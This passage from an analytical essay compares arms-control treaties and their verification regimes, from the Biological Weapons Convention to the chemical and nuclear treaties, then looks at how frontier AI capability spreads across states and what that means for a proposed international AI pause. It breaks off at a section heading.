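Each of 50 states would have to be about 99.8 per cent reliable for the group to have the same 90 per cent chance of full compliance as a group of two.

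The Convention's history fits this prediction fairly well. Three governments are firmly known to have run offensive programmes after 1975. If about 100 were capable of it, 97 per cent abstained, and at that rate the chance that all 100 would abstain is under 5 per cent. So at least one state will probably break a ban that many could break. But this calculation treats all states as equally likely to cheat and all breaches as equally bad.

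States differ widely in how much they want the weapon. Suppose that 45 of the 50 have no use for it and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of complying, while the other five are tempted and each has only an 80 per cent chance. The chance that all 50 comply is about 31 per cent. Removing the 45 uninterested states from the treaty would raise the chance of full compliance only to 33 per cent, while removing the five tempted ones would raise it to 96 per cent.

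States also do not decide independently. A government that discovers a neighbour's programme has a reason to start its own, and some Soviet weapons scientists told themselves that the Americans were cheating too. In the extreme case, where each of 50 states has a 5 per cent chance of cheating and they all copy one another, the chance of full compliance would be 95 per cent, the same as for one state, and the chance that all 50 cheated would be 5 per cent. The average number of violators would still be 2.5, but they would cheat all at once instead of a few at a time.

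The Soviet Union, the largest known violator, was also a superpower and a depositary of the treaty. Under the simple model, a ban signed only by Washington and Moscow would have had a 90 per cent chance of holding, yet it would have covered the Soviet programme and left out South Africa's much smaller one. The model counts each programme as one failure, regardless of its size.

### Four treaties side by side

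Other weapons treaties provide a rough test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

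| | Biological Weapons Convention | NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable states | Probably over 100 | Perhaps 40 | Probably over 100 | Two parties; several outsiders |
| Can inspectors count something scarce? | No | Yes: plutonium and enriched uranium | Partly: stockpiles and some ingredients | Yes: missiles and launchers |
| Civilian overlap | Very high | Moderate | High | Low |
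| Inspection powers | None | Routine inspections; wider access in states that accept it | Routine inspections; challenge inspections on request | Inspections for 13 years |
| Known or alleged breaches | Soviet Union, South Africa; Iraq before it ratified | Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran, Syria | Libya, Syria; Russia, which denies it | Russia, which denies it |

The numbers of capable states are rough estimates. The figure of 40 for nuclear weapons was circulating around 2004, when Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), cited it. The breaches listed for the NPT are those of the six states that the IAEA's board has found in violation of their inspection agreements.

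The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has more recorded breaches than the Biological Weapons Convention, though fewer states could build a nuclear weapon than a biological one. One reason is that a nuclear bomb is worth more to a government than a biological weapon. Another is that the IAEA has inspectors who look for violations, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

The INF Treaty had only two parties, yet the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which was never a party, was free to build such missiles. Keeping a treaty small reduces the number of possible violators, but it leaves every other capable state free to build the weapons its members have given up.

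An even closer comparison is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed with the United States in May 1972, a few weeks after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It broke that treaty too, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, while it was still under construction, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989. The biological programme was far bigger, but Western governments had no convincing evidence of it until a defector arrived in 1989. The radar was easier to detect because it was visible from space and had a recognisable shape, whereas a biological weapons laboratory looks like other laboratories. The number of parties to each treaty made little difference to detection.

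### What nuclear inspectors can count

Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium and separate plutonium for a power station, which are also the hardest steps towards a bomb. In return, it must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it, under a system known as safeguards. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras between visits. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent system of safeguards.

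Inspectors can count only the nuclear material they know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear programme, partly at sites next to the ones they had been visiting. States then negotiated an Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

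North Korea shows that governments can catch a state breaking a treaty and still fail to stop it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples that did not match North Korea's declaration about plutonium. It refused them access to two more sites, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Although only one state was at issue, other governments could not agree on a punishment that would change its mind without risking a war.

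### The chemical treaty's record

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful comparison because about as many states could make chemical weapons as biological ones, using an industry found almost everywhere. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so a large number of capable states does not by itself make a ban impossible to inspect.

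The Chemical Weapons Convention has a ban based on purpose, much like the one in the biological treaty, but it also lists chemicals to guide inspections. One list covers warfare agents and close precursors with hardly any peaceful use, a second covers chemicals that industry uses in limited amounts, and a third covers those it uses in bulk. The rules are strictest for the chemicals with the fewest civilian uses. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW planned about 240 inspections of industrial sites a year, twice the number of visits proposed in the failed protocol to the biological treaty.

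The main achievement of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined, is the destruction of stockpiles. No other treaty has led to the supervised destruction of so many weapons of mass destruction. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Both countries missed the extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, and inspectors verified the work.

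The OPCW has been much less successful with states that hid something. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American bombing after the sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. UN and OPCW investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. They blamed the Syrian air force for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. Chlorine is particularly hard to control because cities use it to treat drinking water, so no inspectorate could take it away.

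Members of the chemical treaty can settle disagreements by vote, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15. The Security Council could do more, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria, its ally, and in 2017 ended the joint investigation that had blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than he had declared.

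Russia's case is harder still for inspectors. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury with a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, and several governments blamed it again after a similar poison nearly killed Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. OPCW laboratories identified the poisons, but no accounting system designed for thousands of tonnes would detect the amount needed to kill one person.

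The chemical treaty thus deals well with large stockpiles and factories but badly with small secret ones, and a biological treaty with inspectors would probably have roughly the same weakness. The governments that did most to discredit the chemical treaty were again a major power and an ally under its protection.

### How much can a state safely show?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains treaty failure without referring to the number of parties. Two rivals could save money by agreeing not to build weapons, but they seldom reach such agreements. A state could ease its rival's fear of cheating by allowing inspections everywhere, but those inspections would also show the rival where the state is weak.

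Their model has two states. State B can work on a weapon in secret, and state A can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. They can avoid these costs if B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with a better settlement of their disputes. Without any inspections, B will keep the bargain only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that A detects the work if it doesn't produce the weapon. S is the total the two states save by having a deal, and so the most that A can offer B. W is what B could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what B would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of the work. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts later gains. The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

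In an invented example that ignores δ, S is 1, W − V is 5 and k is 0.1. If secret work has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, A needs a chance of detection of nearly 88 per cent. A therefore has to watch much more closely for a weapon that a state can make quickly.

If A's satellites and spies do not reveal enough to satisfy it, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. But inspectors may learn things that would help A in a war. Past some level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness is both enough for A and safe for B. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

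The argument has been tested on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The 1920s and 1930s are especially useful because the same great powers discussed limits on several kinds of weapon. They limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because reservists and civilian aircraft could be mobilised quickly and checking them would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how dangerously low its own stocks had run, which a cabinet minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

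In the INF negotiations, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty limited access to production plants. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Better inspection methods made the agreement possible, while the number of parties stayed at two.

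The paper's third case is Iraq, where the security service that hid weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so searching for the weapons also exposed his protection. American intelligence also used the inspection teams to spy, and captured recordings support the claim that Saddam feared this. The paper is less accurate on the biological programme. It credits the programme's discovery mostly to the defection of Saddam's son-in-law, but Iraq had already admitted to the programme under pressure from inspectors. The claim that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections without this danger is also too strong, since the paper accepts that Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

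### What the model leaves out about biology

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, but their model fits the American decision to sign it fairly well. American officials believed that a cheat would gain little. If that gain, W − V, is small enough, so is the right side of the inequality, and a deal can hold without inspectors. However, Coe and Vaynman assume that each side knows how much the other values the weapon. In 1972 Washington did not know how much Moscow valued germ weapons, so it accepted a deal that could not keep the Soviet Union from cheating.

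Coe and Vaynman also set aside states that would not arm even without a deal, on the grounds that these need no treaty. That is reasonable in a study of arms races, but it excludes most of the Convention's members. There is nothing to deter in these countries, so adding another 50 like them would barely affect how hard the ban is to enforce. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and find that the main results hold, but they don't extend it to a hundred states.

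The model also assumes that inspectors can miss a violation but never accuse an innocent state. According to the paper, a modest rate of false alarms would not make much difference, but a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain. False alarms are a large part of the problem in biology.

Other scholars doubt that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments also negotiate to gain an advantage over a rival. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should want it at the lowest cost. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, says that analysts should ask why adversaries would negotiate before asking how to enforce a deal. The American think tank NIPP (2026) makes a more hostile argument, that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because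 it wants to protect the agreement. If that's right, better monitoring would not help much. The weak Western response to Sverdlovsk supports the point, though governments also lacked proof at the time.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Coe and Vaynman focus mainly on military secrets, but drug companies were among the most vocal American opponents of biological inspections. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds commercial secrets to the argument. It describes each weapon technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which affects how much else an inspector might learn.

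Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical appearance, how far its military and civilian development follow the same path, where and how states deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. They judge integration by the technology's range of uses and its cost, since cheap technology spreads further. Combining the two measures gives four groups of technologies.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
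|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Intrusive inspections possible: nuclear and chemical technology |
| Many uses | Limited inspections or spying: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone", with the worst prospects: cyber weapons, satellites after 1970, biology after 1953 |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector learns little about either. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They did not mention a wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

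Nearly every government in the world has accepted the NPT, yet just two countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Inspectors could have examined spacecraft before launch, but the Reagan administration thought this would reveal too much about other systems.

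The two theories differ over why the superpowers failed to freeze their long-range missiles in 1964 but limited them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites could already find Soviet launch sites in 1962, but the United States could not tell which were for space flights, because military and civilian rockets used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, which distinguished them from space rockets. Both changes probably helped, but neither had anything to do with the number of capable states.

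### The awkward case of biology

Vaynman and Volpe examine 29 episodes in the history of 24 technologies. They grade 23 as strong support for their theory, five as neutral, and one, biology after 1953, as "moderate" support. The theory implies that a treaty on biological weapons should have been nearly impossible, but states signed one in 1972. They argue that the case still fits because the treaty has no verification and the Soviet Union broke it. That is a fair description of the treaty, but the theory is hard to refute if both a missing treaty and a weak one count in its favour.

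The comparison with chemistry raises a more serious difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe give both technologies the same scores, because each has few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemistry among the technologies that states can inspect and biology in the "dead zone". They attribute the difference to whether industry's concerns prevailed. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was a mature industry, used to regulation and with few secrets left to protect, and governments persuaded it to accept inspectors. Biotechnology firms depended on new discoveries and fought inspections hard.

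This explanation is plausible for 2001, when American officials and companies resisted the protocol, but less so for 1972. According to the paper's own history, commercial genetic engineering took off only after a new technique appeared in 1973, so the industry could hardly have kept inspectors out of a treaty that states had already signed. The paper acknowledges that other factors mattered, including the American belief that cheating brought little benefit. The two scores therefore do not predict which of the two technologies would get inspectors. Explaining that requires knowing something about the companies and how much the armies wanted the weapons.

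Biology's score is also debatable. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), the editors summarise a later essay by Volpe as finding that biotechnology is highly integrated in both the military and the civilian economy. In the 2023 data, military integration is scored as low because army research on materials and medicine is counted as civilian. With a high military score, biology would fall in the dead zone without needing a special argument, and its scores would no longer match those of chemistry.

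Nathan Paxton, who edited the collection, suggests in his own essay that weapons work in biology may also become easier to distinguish from peaceful work as a programme advances. Early research can look innocent, but preparing an agent for use as a weapon involves steps with fewer peaceful explanations. If so, a single score for biology leaves out a difference between early and late stages that inspectors could use, provided they arrived when those later steps were visible but could still be stopped.

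### What the number still changes

Neither theory shows that the number of capable states is irrelevant. Vaynman and Volpe chose not to sort treaties into bilateral and multilateral ones, and they acknowledge that the effect of technology may vary with the number of actors. Four treaties are also far too few to separate one cause from another. The number of capable states tends to rise with civilian overlap, because a technology with many peaceful uses spreads to many countries. Someone who compared only the missile and biological weapons treaties would find that the one with more capable states was harder to inspect, and might attribute to the number of states a difficulty caused by the overlap. The chemical treaty is the main reason to doubt that the number is the cause, since it has inspectors even though many states could make chemical weapons.

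A larger number of capable states makes an anonymous attack harder to trace. If only two countries could have made the weapon and one were attacked, the other would be the obvious suspect. If a hundred could have made it, an attacker might hope to escape identification, and the threat of retaliation would deter it much less. A larger membership also means that more governments can block a decision under the consensus rule, although members of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoid some of this problem by voting.

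A larger number of capable states would also give an inspectorate more work, but the workload depends more on the number of sites than on the number of states. Inspecting fifty small countries with one vaccine plant each would take much less work than inspecting the United States, which has thousands of relevant sites.

Fear that more states will acquire a weapon can help to produce a treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The NPT fits that description. Matthew Meselson's 1969 argument about cheap weapons and poorer countries rested on a similar fear.

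Given these other factors, the number of capable states explains why perfect compliance is unlikely, and partly why it is hard to negotiate a ban and trace an attack. It explains very little about which treaties have inspectors or why the worst violations happened. The number of states that are both capable and tempted is a better guide, and it is much smaller. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection cites Seth Carus's finding that only 23 countries had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme in the century after 1915, and most had given it up by the time they joined the Convention.

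Paxton doubts that outsiders can judge a state's intentions accurately as events unfold, especially in biology, where almost any capability could have a harmless purpose. That would make it hard for inspectors to concentrate on the governments tempted to build biological weapons.

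## Is AI capability spreading as biotechnology did?

Biotechnology spread over several decades, as countries trained biologists and built drug and vaccine industries. The ability to run a powerful AI model spreads within months, because some companies publish their models for anyone to download. But the ability to train the best models has hardly spread. In late 2026, only the United States and China had developers whose models were the most capable in the world or close to it.

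A developer trains a language model by feeding it huge amounts of text and practice problems and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. The cost depends largely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which analysts count in FLOP. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, which most leading American companies keep secret while selling access to the model over the internet. If a developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can run it on their own machines.

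### Which states can do what

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

| Ability | States that had it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
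| Training a model at or near the frontier | The United States, with China some months behind |
| Training a model a year or so behind | Perhaps five to fifteen |
| Running a downloaded model | Nearly all |

The range of five to fifteen is a guess, since nobody keeps an official count. France is the clearest case in Europe. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about the same on Epoch's index as an American model from October 2024. OpenAI's o3 was already 12 points ahead of both. In December 2025 Mistral published the weights of a bigger model, Mistral Large 3, which it said it had trained on 3,000 Nvidia chips. Developers in Canada, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also train their own language models.

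The list is much longer if it includes older or smaller models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, over half of the known large-scale models came from the United States and a quarter from China, but EU countries had produced 45 and Britain 41. But Epoch's threshold for "large-scale" is 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and the biggest recent training runs have used thousands of times more.

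Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch credits its models to both countries in one dataset and to the United States alone in another. Counting by where the chips are would give different results again. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, whose author favours slowing AI down if safety requires it, describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there, and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it. Hosting the servers hardly makes Malaysia an AI power, since it makes neither the chips nor the models.

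### How soon anyone can download it

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag is to take a new one and find when a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI has done this with its general index, and its *Open-weight models* also lists a later comparison of cyber skills, meaning the ability to break into computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also measured cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who used a different general index.

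| Measurement | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, Kimi K3 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | 93 days |
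| Raschka, December 2026, Amazon Ergo (United States) | General | 177 days |

These figures agree fairly well, given that the tests differed. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as a model from the previous November. The gap had narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

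The gap between open-weight and closed models may since have widened again for cyber skills. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

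Measuring how long ago the leading models reached a follower's current level can also make the follower seem closer than it is. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch's index, but projected that Chinese models would need about 11 months from the release of Mythos Preview to match it. The projection extrapolates from a few points, so the exact number doesn't mean much. The lags may also be too short because they are counted from public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

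Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had declared the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. But a small difference in score can represent months of work. Epoch's four-month lag, for example, was a difference of 8 points on an index where the leaders scored about 158, or 5 per cent.

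Running a downloaded model takes much less hardware than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight high-end chips each. A ministry or university in almost any country could afford those servers. In 2025 Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

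Serving an AI model to a whole population can take more computing capacity than its developer has. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

This kind of spread depends on decisions by a few companies. Meta promoted open-weight models in 2024 but later turned towards closed ones, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. Amazon published Ergo in December 2026. If the leading open-weight developers all stopped publishing, the lag would start to grow, but nobody could recall the models already released. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and run copies without monitoring.

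### The cost of staying in front

Training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost has been growing 2.4-fold a year. The data centres cost far more. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, says that leading developers will soon have sites that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest 500 billion dollars in American data centres over four years. Its first large site, at Abilene in Texas, was designed for about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Very few governments or companies could afford a project of this size.

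The chips are even more concentrated. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced machines for making chips, and it isn't allowed to sell them to China. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power, much of it rented abroad. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* concludes that China's other supposed advantages matter much less. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't make up for missing chips and memory.

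Ho tries to explain how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay only months behind them. These smaller developers have good ideas, but the leaders do too and can run more experiments. The smaller developers also copy published ideas, although the leaders read the same papers. One small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

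Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers most. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to transfer much of one model's skill to another, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. He guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that it closes about half of the gap between American and Chinese models.

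A developer that relies on distillation needs somebody else to build the stronger model and sell access to it, so China would probably be further behind if it had to work alone. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware report *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, because American companies were making distillation harder and the US government had tightened the rules on renting chips. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro shows no such slowdown, but Moonshot may have trained that model before the new rules had much effect.

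### What a follower needs after three years

Leading gets more expensive every year, but reaching any fixed level gets cheaper, because developers find ways to get the same result from less compute. Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it will take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

The table below gives results for two rates and converts them into hardware. The conversion is based on assumed values of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip (roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100), a run of 100 days, and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

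| | FLOP needed | Chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | $700 million |
| After one year, threefold improvement a year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | $230 million |
| After one year, sixfold | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 | $120 million |
| After three years, threefold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $26 million |
| After three years, sixfold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 670 | $3 million |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At the threefold rate, a developer could reach today's level in three years with slightly less compute than that. By June 2025, Epoch had found more than 30 models of roughly GPT-4's scale. At the sixfold rate, many universities could afford the training run.

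However, one state can account for many of the thirty models. Epoch AI concentrated its search for models of this size on seven companies known to have enough hardware, six of them American and one, ByteDance, Chinese. It looked for others by checking published test scores, so it could have missed a model that nobody had tested in public.

The rate of improvement is very uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. Over three years, that interval would reduce 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to between 3.4 × 10²⁴ and 8.4 × 10²⁵, a 25-fold range. The sixfold rate is slightly above the fastest rate in that interval, but the study came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step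 by step and brought an unusually large gain.

Comparing individual models doesn't settle the question either, because some pairs suggest that followers need a lot of hardware and others suggest that they need very little. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4, released two years earlier, by more than 10 points on Epoch's index with about a sixth of the compute. That implies that compute efficiency improved at least 2.5-fold a year. But in January 2026, less than seven months after xAI released Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored it with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, Epoch calls its estimate of Grok 4's compute speculative, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of distilling from Claude.

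The example also counts only the final training run. Developers use most of their compute on experiments, so a state with no experience would probably need many more than 5,400 chips. Most studies of efficiency have covered pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from raw text, and efficiency may improve at a different rate in later stages. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026.

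If spending on the largest training runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the leaders' effective compute will grow 7.2-fold a year, or about 370-fold in three years, even if chips don't improve. A country that reached the leaders' current level in 2029 would be further behind them than China is now.

Both trends cause problems for rules based on a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI has pointed out that such a threshold will cover more and more models unless regulators raise it. It can also miss capable models. Kimi K2.5 was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, yet it scored 22 points above GPT-4.

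### Copying a model and learning a skill

A copy of a model's weights can do everything the original can. Microbes are similar in that a small sample can grow into as much as anyone wants, but handling them takes skill that depends on tacit knowledge and doesn't come with the sample. Someone who downloads a model gets the result of its developers' skill in a file, and needs only ordinary computer engineers to run it.

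Training a model is more like laboratory work, because much of the knowledge is held by experienced teams. American companies pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and people who change jobs carry ideas with them. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. This probably slows China only a little. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model in 2024, several competitors built their own within months.

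Training at the frontier also requires enormous data centres. One that uses as much power as a city needs its own substations and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A biological weapons programme needs nothing so conspicuous. However, satellite pictures do not show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions, a distinction that matters for checking an AI agreement. In three years, a few thousand chips may be enough to reach today's frontier, and they would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre.

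A state never needed the newest biotechnology to be dangerous, so the number of capable states grew as ordinary biology spread. How closely AI follows that pattern depends on which capability people worry about. The number of states that can build the most capable models of the day has stayed at one or two since 2023, so a danger that comes only from those models has not spread in the same way. But if a fixed level of skill is enough to be dangerous, more states reach that level every year, and nearly all of them do once somebody publishes a model that has it.

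Some cyber skills have already spread in this way. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

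## What does the Convention imply for an agreement to pause AI?

An AI pause would be an agreed halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI models. Researchers have drafted treaties for a pause, but governments are not negotiating one. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspectors. It does not list the Biological Weapons Convention among the treaties it drew on.

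People who bring up the Convention disagree about its lessons. It could show that states should agree on inspections before more of them acquire a technology, or that a norm can hold without inspectors. Some writers conclude that states will run secret programmes if nobody checks their promises. Others think the comparison fails because AI is worth far more to governments than biological weapons ever were.

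### Agreeing before the technology spreads

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for acting early. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes human survival is threatened by superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop its development, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

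In their view, delay makes a pause harder to verify because AI chips spread to more places and governments have time to build secret data centres. A pause also needs to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them.

Scher and colleagues base this argument on the chip industry, but the Convention's history partly supports it. The biotechnology companies that resisted inspections in the 1990s hardly existed in 1972. If the treaty had provided for inspections from the start, those companies would have been used to them as they grew. But governments did not agree on inspections in 1972 either, even though few armies wanted the weapons.

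Nuclear history suggests that governments can add inspections later if they already have a weaker system in place. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI and giving it legal powers that governments could quickly extend.

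The Convention had no verification system to extend, so the negotiators of the 1990s had to design a whole one at once, when the affected industry was already established. This seems a better reason to start early on AI than the number of capable states.

### A norm without inspectors

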